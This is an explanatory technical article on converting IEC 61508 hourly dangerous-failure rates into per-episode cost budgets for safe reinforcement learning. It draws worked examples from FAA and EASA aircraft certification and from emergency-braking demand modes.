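# Converting a Failure Rate per Hour into a Cost Budget per Episode in Reinforcement Learning

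## From a rate per hour to a probability per episode

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure can injure people, such as the circuit that stops a press when a hand enters it. Engineers in this field state their targets as rates, for example at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation. Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It practises in episodes, each of which runs from a reset to an end state or a time limit. Researchers who also want the agent to behave safely usually add a second number, a cost, and limit how much cost the agent may collect in one episode.

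Training a robot to an hourly safety target therefore requires converting a rate per hour into a limit per episode. If the rate is constant, the conversion takes one line of algebra. Most of the difficulty comes from the units and from what exactly the training program counts as a cost.

λ is the hazard rate, per hour unless stated otherwise. T is the duration of an episode in physical time, and f is the control frequency, or how many times per second the agent chooses an action. An episode has N = fT steps when T is in seconds. The cost budget d is the upper limit on the expected total cost of an episode, and the violation probability δ is the chance that an episode contains at least one violation.

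### Hazard rate and PFH

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a dangerous event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the probability of failure between t and t + Δt, given no failure up to t, divided by Δt, in the limit as Δt shrinks to zero. *Failure rate function*, a teaching page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), explains that the rate times a short interval is roughly the chance of failing in that interval. A machine with a hazard rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour has a chance of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ of failing dangerously in the next minute.

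IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a closely related quantity, the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour. Its abbreviation, PFH, comes from an older name that began with "probability". IEC's dictionary entry *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour* (2025) gives the unit as 1/h and notes that only the acronym is still in use. The old name was a bad one because a probability has no unit and cannot exceed 1. A frequency of 10⁻⁷ per hour over a fleet's 10⁸ hours, for example, gives ten expected failures. Yet another note in the same entry still equates PFH with a probability of dangerous failures per hour, so it is not surprising that people still read the figure as a bare probability.

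IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The bands below come from the 2010 edition, as reprinted in the book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*.

| SIL | PFH, dangerous failures per hour | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
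| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

Which column applies depends on how often the function has to act. Each situation in which it has to act is called a demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, set the dividing line at one demand a year. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand below that rate, and PFH above it or when the function works continuously. A robot continuously controlled by a learned policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) therefore belongs in the PFH column.

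The lower limits are caps on what anyone may claim, and the standard allows no claim better than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They do not require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in a billion hours, as a literal reading would suggest. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody observes such a frequency on one machine. These bands are still current. Voting on a third edition of the standard's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), whose list of main changes includes a clarification about artificial intelligence but no new bands. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

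PFH differs slightly from the hazard rate. The hazard rate is conditional on no failure so far, while PFH is an unconditional average that counts a system's fifth failure as much as its first. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, show that the two have the same value when failures arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), but warn that the concepts still differ. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* goes further and equates the rate of a Poisson process exactly with PFH. The difference hardly matters for small probabilities, but for large ones it corresponds to a choice between two ways of recording cost.

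Only part of a PFH target is available to the policy. Rausand and Lundteigen compute the PFH of a safety function as the sum over its sensors, its logic and the parts that act, such as brakes. If the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the sensors and brakes together account for 8 × 10⁻⁸, that leaves 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the policy, and every episode budget shrinks by a factor of five. These budgets may be somewhat stricter than necessary, because not every dangerous failure ends in harm. Lundteigen and Rausand give the frequency of hazardous events as at most the PFH.

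### The budget in a constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit d. It has become the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The agent then has to maximise its expected reward among the policies that satisfy

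expected total cost of an episode ≤ d.

The constraint is on an average over many episodes. A single episode may cost far more than d, as long as others cost less. (The survey's general formula also discounts later costs, which changes the conversion; the sums here are undiscounted. The survey also uses λ for Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable penalty weights in many training algorithms. Here λ is only ever the hazard rate.)

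Kushwaha and colleagues point out that if the program records a cost of 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is essentially the probability of failure, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. This holds if the agent can enter a failure state only once per episode, or if the program ignores later entries. It does not hold for a dwell cost, which the program records at every step spent in an unsafe state, because a single event can then add many units of cost.

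The survey also describes a stricter requirement, that no step of any episode ever violates the constraint. No policy with a hazard rate above zero can meet this in the long run, so it doesn't suit an hourly target. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more suitable definition, which counts a policy as safe if the probability of visiting an unsafe state within a given time horizon stays below a threshold. The threshold δ can be converted to an hourly rate only if the horizon T is also given.

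### Deriving the episode probability

Let R(t) be the probability that no violation has happened by time t. To survive until t + Δt, the agent has to survive until t and then get through the short interval Δt, which it does with probability of about 1 − λΔt. So

R(t + Δt) ≈ R(t) (1 − λΔt).

Subtract R(t) from both sides, divide by Δt and let Δt go to zero, and the slope of R is −λR. The function that starts at 1 and has this slope is R(t) = exp(−λt). Survival over a whole episode therefore has probability exp(−λT), and

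δ = 1 − exp(−λT).

λ and T must be in the same unit of time, so if the rate is per hour, T for a 10-second episode is 10/3600. *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives 0.6321 as the probability of failure within 100 hours at a rate of 0.01 failures per hour. Multiplying the rate by the time would give 1, or certain failure.

For small λT the multiplication is fine. Expanding the exponential gives

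δ = λT − (λT)²/2 + (λT)³/6 − …

so λT is always a little too high, by at most (λT)²/2. At λT = 0.01 it overshoots by half a percent, at 0.1 by about 5%, and at 1 by 58%. The direction matters slightly, since someone who uses λT as the limit on δ permits a bit more than the target rate.

Solving the formula for the rate gives λ = −ln(1 − δ)/T, the highest rate that a limit of δ permits. On a 10-second episode, a violation probability of 0.1 corresponds to 38 violations per hour, nearly four million times the upper limit of SIL 1, although 0.1 may sound cautious to someone used to simulated benchmarks.

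If the rate changes during the episode, the product λT gives way to the accumulated hazard, the integral of the rate over the episode:

H = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt, and δ = 1 − exp(−H).

IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives this as the general relation between hazard and survival, and it holds for any λ(t). NIST suggests approximating a changing rate by stretches of constant rate, which turns the integral into a sum. For example, a 10-second episode might have nine quiet seconds at 10⁻⁸ per hour and one risky second at 10⁻⁶ per hour. The sum is (9 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶)/3600, or about 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the risky second contributes 92% of it. A constant rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would give the same δ, so the episode probability depends only on the average rate over the episode.

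### The probability per control step

A training program works in steps, and each step lasts 1/f seconds. With λ in units per second, the probability of a violation in one step, given none before it, is

p = 1 − exp(−λ/f).

An hourly rate needs a further division by 3600, so at 50 Hz the exponent is λ/180,000. An episode without a violation has to get through all N steps, which happens with probability

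(1 − p)ᴺ = exp(−λ/f)ᴺ = exp(−λN/f) = exp(−λT),

because N/f = T. The control frequency cancels. Doubling f halves the exponent for each step and doubles the number of steps, and the episode figure stays where it was.

This multiplication assumes that the chance of surviving a step, given survival up to that step, is the same at every step. It does not require successive steps to be independent, which would be a poor assumption for moments 20 milliseconds apart. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these conditional chances is the chance of surviving all the steps, even if the steps are dependent.

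Safety engineers have already made this move for machine learning components. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes an upper limit L on PFH and a request rate D, and requires the component to give an acceptable output with probability

P > 1 − L/D.

If each control step is one request, D is 180,000 per hour at 50 Hz, and L/D approximates p for small values. For L = 10⁻⁷, the permitted failure probability per request is 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. In the paper's example, a component outputs normally distributed distances. A range that leaves out only 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ of that distribution extends about 7.2 standard deviations to each side of the mean. The range's reliability then depends almost entirely on whether the errors are still normally distributed that far out, and a test set of ordinary size contains no data there.

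### First-violation budgets and event-count budgets

A target rate leads to different values of d depending on what happens after a violation.

Suppose first that the program records a cost of 1 at the first violation and nothing afterwards, perhaps because the episode ends there. The total cost is then either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a 1, and the budget is

d = 1 − exp(−λT).

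Now suppose the episode continues, and every separate dangerous event costs 1. The total cost is the number of events. For events that arrive at a constant rate, Rausand and Lundteigen give the expected number in a time t as λt, so

d = λT.

| λT | First-violation budget | Event-count budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 (short by about 10⁻¹¹) | 25 |

The gap between the two budgets comes from repeat events. At λT = 1, independent events leave 37% of episodes with no violation, 37% with exactly one and 26% with two or more. A cost that counts only the first violation in each episode leaves out the rest. At λT = 0.1, fewer than one episode in 200 has a second violation, so the two budgets are nearly equal.

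Confusing the expected number of events with the probability of at least one can make the constraint either useless or too strict. If the designer sets d = 1, meaning an average of one event per episode, but the program records only the first violation in each episode, the constraint has no effect because no policy can exceed it. If the designer sets d = 0.63, meaning a 63% chance of at least one event per episode, but the program counts every event, the agent has to keep its rate 37% below the target. A published budget of 25 must be a count of events or steps, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

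An event-count budget d below 1 also limits δ, the fraction of episodes with a violation. Each such episode costs at least 1, so δ cannot exceed the average cost, and a policy that meets the budget has δ ≤ d. This bound does not depend on the Poisson assumption, so it holds even when events come in clusters.

The same split appears when engineers estimate a rate from observed failures. For a system that is the last layer of protection, IEC 61508 approximates PFH as F(T)/T, where F(T) is the probability of failure by time T. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this works only for short intervals, because F(T) cannot exceed 1 and the ratio therefore falls towards zero as T grows. At λT = 25, the ratio is λ/25. Engineers can avoid the problem by dividing the number of failures by the hours the agent ran, counting each terminated episode only up to the moment it ended.

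### A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour

At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, the two budgets agree to at least six digits for any episode of ordinary length, so the table gives one set of figures for both. It lists the correct values for an agent that acts 50 times a second, followed by the results of two common errors.

| Span | Steps | Correct probability | If 10⁻⁷ is the per-step figure | 1 − exp(−λT) in single precision |
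|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 1 hour | 180,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.018 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8-hour shift | 1,440,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Copying the hourly failure rate into a field that applies to each step is a unit error. At 50 Hz, it makes the limit 180,000 times too lax, so the robot may fail once in 56 hours instead of once in ten million hours. Copying the rate into a field that applies to each 10-second episode makes the limit 360 times too lax. This permits 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high for even the lowest level in the SIL table.

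Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, where they trained a robot arm to grasp objects and assessed it against IEC 61508. They divided the total number of operating steps by the number of collisions and speed violations, and got mean times to failure of between 440 and 742 steps across their setups. They used the inverse of these figures, 0.0013 to 0.0023, as a probability of failure on demand, which falls in the SIL 2 band of the right-hand column. But this is a probability per step, which equals a probability per demand only if every control step is a demand. In that case demands arrive far more often than once a year, so the PFH column applies, which is also where Lundteigen and Rausand place machinery. At one step per second, the best result (742 steps) means almost five failures an hour, against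 a SIL 2 limit of one per million hours, and the hourly rate is higher still at higher control frequencies.

Abbas and colleagues treat the recorded failures as non-hazardous, and an industrial safety expert took part in the rating. PFH covers only dangerous failures, so the arm's true PFH may be much lower than five per hour. But if the recorded failures are non-hazardous, the count of 742 steps is not evidence for any SIL, because it does not count dangerous failures.

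The table's last column shows a rounding error. Single precision, the usual number format in deep learning, keeps about seven significant digits, and the representable numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. When x is smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸, exp(−x) rounds to 1, so 1 − exp(−x) comes out as exactly zero. The figure for an hour is nonzero but 19% too high. Single precision can store 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ itself, but that value is lost when exp(−x) is rounded to 1. Most numerical libraries have a function called expm1, which computes exp(x) − 1 without this intermediate rounding, so −expm1(−λT) gives the right answer. At these magnitudes, λT does too. Multiplying together 500 survival probabilities of 1 − 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ fails in the same way because each factor rounds to 1, and adding up the hazards avoids the problem.

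A correctly computed budget can still be useless for training. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a common scheme that raises the penalty weight when the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it otherwise. With 1,000 ten-second episodes per update, the measured average cost is either 0 or at least 0.001, which is 3.6 million times the budget. An agent exactly on target would average one violation per 3.6 billion episodes, so the penalty weight would fall through almost all of training, even for an agent thousands of times worse than the target.

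### What the formula assumes

A constant rate means that an agent seven hours into a shift is as likely to fail in the next minute as one fresh from a reset. Hardware often has a varying rate, which falls as early defects show up, levels off, and rises again with wear. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that software can have a failure rate too, despite the older objection that the same input always produces the same failure. The process that presents the inputs may well be random, and then so are the failures. This seems right for a trained policy too, but it means that λ depends on both the policy and its surroundings. A rate measured in one simulator need not hold in a warehouse with different traffic. And since the chapter treats changed software as a new item, retraining the policy calls for a new estimate. A separate problem, and a serious one for AI agents on long tasks, is whether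 a rate from short episodes carries over to much longer ones.

Whether events are independent matters when the starting point is a PFH, which counts all failures. Suppose dangerous events come in bursts of five, because a robot that has hit one shelf tends to hit the next few. With an average of one event per episode, the event-count budget is still 1. But there are only 0.2 bursts per episode, so the probability of at least one violation is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 0.18, compared with 0.63 if events were independent. A designer who set the limit on this probability at 0.63 would allow five times as many events as the target.

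The simulator has to detect every violation without raising false alarms. If it registers only 90% of violations, the budget has to shrink to 90% of its nominal value to hold the true rate at the target. False alarms are a bigger problem when the target rate is this low. One false alarm per thousand hours is 10,000 times the target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so almost all of the recorded cost would come from false alarms.

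Finally, the formula uses the whole of T as time at risk. An hourly target usually covers all hours of operation, including quiet ones, so λT is the right exponent only if a simulated episode contains danger in the same proportion. Training episodes often contain proportionally more, because simulating hours of empty corridor wastes computing time. An episode that consists only of demands needs a different budget.

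## Airliner certification: probability per flight hour and probability per flight

An airliner's flight is a good example of an episode because it begins with a checked aircraft, ends at a gate and has a fairly predictable length. Regulators set targets per flight hour while engineers analyse one flight at a time, so the aviation industry has been converting between the two for decades.

### Average probability per flight hour

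The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its current method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It defines the average probability per flight hour as a quotient. The top is the number of times a failure is predicted to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type, and the bottom is the total hours those airplanes will fly. In practice, engineers take the probability δ that the failure occurs on a flight of mean duration T, and divide:

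average probability per flight hour = δ/T.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses nearly the same words in AMC 25.1309. Like PFH, probability per flight hour is a frequency despite its name.

For a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, EASA and the FAA both want a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. According to EASA, serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's description, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the limit. The FAA traces this scheme to the British certification of Concorde in the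 1960s. Applying 10⁻⁹ per hour to everything a learned policy could do wrong is therefore a hundred times stricter than the regulators' limit for all of an airliner's systems combined.

At 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a 2-hour flight and 10⁻⁸ for a 10-hour flight. Ten million flight hours contain five million of the short flights or one million of the long ones, and either way the expected number of accidents from this one failure is 0.01. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* derives the hourly limit, δ/T < 10⁻⁹, from the requirement that the failure have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in ten million flight hours.

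The FAA accepts a probability within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are imprecise. The factor of five between a 2-hour and a 10-hour flight is larger than this tolerance, so engineers have to get the flight duration T right. The FAA also forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, so meeting the probability target is not enough to get a design approved.

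### A failure that can do harm only at landing

Suppose a fault is dangerous only if it occurs during landing. EASA has engineers calculate the probability of failure during the time at risk, here a few minutes, and then divide it by the full duration of an average flight. The permitted probability per landing therefore increases with the average flight duration.

The FAA applies the limit for such a risk to each flight and does not want the risk "averaged out over a flight of mean duration". It converts the probability per flight to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, however long the flight is. The table compares the two methods for a catastrophic failure at landing.

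| Average flight | Landings in 10 million flight hours | EASA limit per landing | Expected accidents | FAA limit per landing | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 |
| 2 hours | 5 million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.005 |
| 10 hours | 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |

EASA's method keeps the number of accidents per hour constant, and the FAA's keeps the number per landing constant. The FAA's rule is ten times stricter than EASA's for 10-hour flights but more lenient for flights shorter than an hour.

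MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA's rule makes no sense. Its author helped write the latest update of ARP 4761, the industry's safety assessment handbook. The article says the reason for dividing by flight length is to put short-haul and long-haul aircraft on an equal footing in deaths per passenger mile, and dividing by one hour defeats that purpose. This seems right arithmetically, since an hourly target gives no reason to choose one hour in particular. But passengers land once per flight, however long it is. The FAA's rule holds every landing to the same risk limit, while EASA's method allows the landing on a 10-hour flight to be five times as risky as the landing on a 2-hour flight.

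The disagreement is about the unit of exposure. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness allows the probability of a mishap to be defined per flying hour or per sortie. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers time, arguing that time exposed to risk relates best to people's lives. It also describes EASA's plan to apply 10⁻⁹ per hour to electric air taxis over congested areas, where flights are likely to be short. For a 15-minute flight, that target allows a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight for a failure that matters only at landing. Applying the FAA's one-hour rule to such flights would allow four times as much.

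The same issue comes up when a robot arm's only dangerous moment is handing an object to a person at the end of each episode. Under an hourly target, stretching the simulated episode from 10 seconds to 60 with harmless motion multiplies the budget for the same hand-over by six. T should be the time between hand-overs in real operation, regardless of the simulator's time limit.

### A fixed risk per episode plus an hourly rate

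Most tasks have both kinds of risk. Let each episode carry a fixed risk a, from its start, its end or some other step that happens once, and let the rest of the episode have a constant hazard rate λ. For small risks the probability of a violation in the episode is about a + λT, and the hourly rate is

a/T + λ.

Shorter episodes raise the hourly rate because the fixed risk recurs more often. The figures below use a = 10⁻⁹ and λ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

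| Episode duration | Risk per episode | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The same aircraft with the same faults meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour only on flights longer than about 67 minutes.

Estimating a and λ separately requires data from episodes of at least two durations. Suppose a robot has a violation in 0.20% of its 10-second episodes and in 0.29% of its 100-second episodes. The extra 90 seconds added 0.09 percentage points, so λ is 10⁻⁵ per second, or 0.036 per hour, and a is 0.19%. Someone who had only the 10-second data would divide 0.20% by 10 seconds and report 0.72 violations per hour. If the robot then runs for eight hours after a single start, and λ stays constant, the true rate is about a twentieth of that. Using only the 100-second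 data is more dangerous because it can underestimate the rate. Someone who did so would report 0.10 violations per hour, but a robot that does 10-second tasks back to back would have about seven times as many.

The FAA's list of accepted probabilities for outside events includes figures per flight and per flight hour. It gives rejected take-offs (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) and abandoned landings (7 × 10⁻⁴) only per flight, which makes sense for events tied to one phase. It gives cargo fires both ways, as 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight and 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Dividing the first figure by the second implies an average flight of 1.1 hours, but the same division for flying faster than the maximum operating speed gives 6.7 hours, so the pairs cannot all describe the same average flight. Looking up the figure in the unit needed is safer than converting from the other unit.

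### Faults that stay hidden between flights

So far we have assumed that every part works at the start of each flight. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a failed backup valve, and it can persist for hundreds of flights until an inspection finds it. Its exposure time is the time between when the part was last known to work and when it will next be known to work.

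Both regulators limit latent failures that leave an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe. In the simplest case, the probability that the latent failure is present must not exceed 1/1000. EASA evaluates this probability on the worst flight, which is the last one before the inspection. Engineers may calculate it as the failure rate times the exposure time, as long as the result is at most 0.1.

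In a worked example from the FAA, a hidden fault arises at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can go undetected for 1,000 hours between checks. Just before a check, the probability that the fault is present is 4 × 10⁻³. The second failure needed for a catastrophe has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a 2.5-hour flight. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the catastrophic target. The design still fails the 1/1000 test because the hidden fault's probability of 4 × 10⁻³ is above that limit. Inspecting every 250 hours would reduce it to 1/1000, which passes.

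MathPages shows why the rate at which a hidden fault arises is a poor measure of its danger. If the fault arises seven times in the life of a fleet and lasts ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights one failure away from catastrophe. If the fault instead lasts 10,000 flights because inspections are that far apart, the fleet makes 70,000 such flights at the same failure rate.

The right quantity is the probability that the fault is present, averaged over all flights between inspections. EASA's formula adds up the probabilities for each flight and divides by the number of flights. The FAA's text specifies the same average, but its 2024 formula for latent faults divides the probability for a single, unspecified flight by the number of flights, which MathPages rightly calls incoherent. In the FAA's own example, there are 400 flights between inspections. If the unspecified flight is the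 last one, the formula gives 4 × 10⁻³/400, or 10⁻⁵, which is the probability that the fault arises on any one flight. The average probability that the fault is present is 2 × 10⁻³, which is 200 times higher.

A similar error occurs in reinforcement learning because a simulator usually resets everything at the start of an episode. Suppose a robot's sensor fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and technicians check it every 500 hours. In operation, the sensor is dead 0.25% of the time on average. In a simulator that restores it before every 10-second episode, the chance that it is dead by the end of an episode is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 90,000 times lower. The agent would almost never practise with a dead sensor, and its measured cost would omit nearly all the violations a dead sensor causes. The designer can correct this by starting 0.25% of episodes with the sensor dead.

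### Episodes of varying duration

Flights vary in length, and so do most training episodes. At a constant rate, the violation probability 1 − exp(−λT) is concave in T. It rises more slowly as T grows, because a longer episode is more likely to have had its first violation already. Using the mean duration in the formula therefore overestimates the average violation probability per episode.

If λ = 1 per hour, and half the episodes last 0.1 hours and half last 1.9 hours, their violation probabilities are 0.10 and 0.85, which average 0.47. Using the mean duration of 1 hour in the formula 1 − exp(−λT) overestimates this average as 0.63. The error shrinks quickly as λ falls.

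| λ per hour | True average | From the mean duration | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.473 | 0.632 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.0915 | 0.0952 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.00991 | 0.00995 | 0.4% |

Let λ be the failure rate per hour and T the flight time in hours. When λT is small, using the mean flight time instead of averaging over the actual flight times overstates the probability of failure per flight by roughly λ² times the variance of T, divided by two. For a fleet that flies equal numbers of 2-hour and 10-hour flights at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the relative error is about one part in 750 million, which is negligible.

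Budgets in training are often much larger, and the error can then matter a lot. Suppose the program records only the first violation in each episode, and the designer uses the mean duration to set d = 0.63 for a target of one violation per hour. With the durations above, a policy can have 3.1 violations per hour and still meet this budget, because short episodes rarely contain a violation even at the higher rate and the program records at most one in each long episode. The correct budget is 0.47. An event-count budget avoids the problem because λT is linear in T, so only the mean duration matters. The approximation a + λT is also linear in T.

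When a catastrophe needs two failures on the same flight, the error is in the opposite direction, and using the mean flight duration understates the average probability. The FAA's example includes a pair of failures with rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. The chance that both happen on one flight grows with T², and at 2.5 hours it is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. If half the flights last 1 hour and half last 4, the mean is still 2.5 hours, but the average probability is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 36% higher. A slow fluid leak is a more extreme case, since it may be harmless on an average flight and critical on a long one. The FAA tells engineers to use a better model than the mean-duration flight in such cases. For the design rules on extended operations, it tells them to assume the longest flight with the longest diversion.

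An episode may also end when the agent finishes its task, in which case the agent influences T. Suppose the target is 3.6 events per hour and episodes last 10 seconds, so the designer sets d = 0.01. If the agent learns to finish in 5 seconds, it can meet the same budget at 7.2 events per hour, twice the target. The designer can prevent this by measuring the mean duration after each round of training and resetting d to λ times that duration. But the agent can then get a larger budget by idling, which lowers a/T without making the risky step safer. When a makes up most of the risk, a fixed limit per episode is the better choice.

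## Emergency braking: episodes that contain only the dangerous moments

An emergency braking policy is idle for most of a drive, so researchers often train it only on the moments when it has to act. In *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019), every episode begins with the car heading towards a spot where a pedestrian will cross. The episode ends when the car or the pedestrian has passed that spot, when the car stops, or when there is an accident.

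A target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, however, covers all hours of driving. Suppose an episode lasts 10 seconds and a real car meets such an obstacle once in 10 hours. Multiplying the rate by the duration gives a budget of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per episode, which is right for ten average seconds of driving, with almost no danger in them. But an episode that starts with an obstacle contains all the danger of 10 hours on the road, so it should get the whole allowance for those 10 hours, which is 10⁻⁶.

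### Demand modes

IEC 61508 classes a safety function as low-demand if it is needed no more than once a year, and as high-demand if it is needed more often. In a third mode, called continuous, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives anti-lock brakes as an example of a function that acts on demand and fly-by-wire aircraft controls as an example of continuous mode. Broken anti-lock brakes cause no harm until a wheel locks, but a dangerous failure of the flight controls leads to a hazard at once unless something else prevents it.

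For the low-demand mode, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the relation

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand.

Write r for the demand rate per hour and p for the probability of failure on demand. Then λ = rp, and the budget for an episode with one demand is

p = λ/r.

With λ = 10⁻⁷ and r = 0.1, p is 10⁻⁶.

Emergency braking is a high-demand function here, since even a car driven only 400 hours a year meets 40 obstacles. Looking up p in the on-demand column of the SIL table therefore gives a misleading grade. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand is better than the SIL 4 band in that column, although the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is only the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A policy that fails once in 2,000 demands falls in the on-demand SIL 3 band, but it fails 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is too often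 even for SIL 1. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* points out that the two columns agree at about one demand per 10,000 hours.

### When demands become frequent

In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), engineers at NTNU and SINTEF, examine the relation at higher demand rates, using a valve system that has to open when pressure builds up in a gas plant. If the demand rate rises from 2 to 20 a year and the tolerable accident rate stays the same, the permitted probability of failure on demand falls from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which moves the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. To meet it with the same hardware, technicians would have to test the system 36 times a year instead of 3.6. With a target ten times stricter, they would need 18 tests for every demand, or 359 a year at 20 demands a year. Lundteigen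 and colleagues call such frequent testing unrealistic, and point out that it would wear out the equipment and that each successful response to a demand is itself a test.

They do not derive a demand rate at which the relation stops being true. A formula that Analog Devices takes from an IEC technical report shows how it fails:

hazard rate = PFH × (1 − exp(−rτ/2)),

where τ is the time between tests. For a single component, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) gives the average probability of failure on demand as PFH × τ/2, since a hidden fault that arises at a random moment is present for half the test interval on average. When demands are rare, the formula therefore reduces to the simple product. When they are frequent, the exponential term vanishes and the hazard rate levels off at the PFH. A broken valve can cause one accident, after which somebody repairs it, but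 the product counts another accident at every further demand until the next test.

The hardware in the NTNU and SINTEF example fails dangerously 0.036 times a year. With one test and 20 demands a year, the product gives 0.36 missed demands that lead to a hazard each year, ten times the number of dangerous failures. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 set a boundary at two demands per test interval, where the product is 58% too high.

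This breakdown applies to faults that persist. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) distinguishes components that fail over time from those that fail when activated. A trained policy that misjudges a pedestrian in an unusual coat fails in the second way, because it may handle the next pedestrian correctly. There is nothing to repair and no test interval, so the expected number of failures per hour is rp however frequent the demands are. The relation is therefore still usable for the policy in high-demand mode, while a dead radar needs the formula with the exponential. If demands merge, as in dense stop-and-go traffic, nobody can count them reliably, so it is better to treat the policy as a continuous-mode function with a time-based budget.

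### The budget per demand

The correct budget of 10⁻⁶ is 3,600 times the naive one because 10 hours contain 3,600 stretches of 10 seconds. The budget λ/r does not depend on the episode's duration, so a 5-second episode and a 20-second episode get the same budget, provided each contains one whole demand.

An overly strict budget makes the policy far harder to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below p takes about 3/p episodes without a failure. The correct budget therefore requires 3 million episodes, or about 8,300 simulated hours, while the naive one requires 11 billion episodes, or 30 million hours. A car would also have to drive 30 million hours without a failure to demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour on the road, so the naive budget eliminates the advantage of simulating only the dangerous moments.

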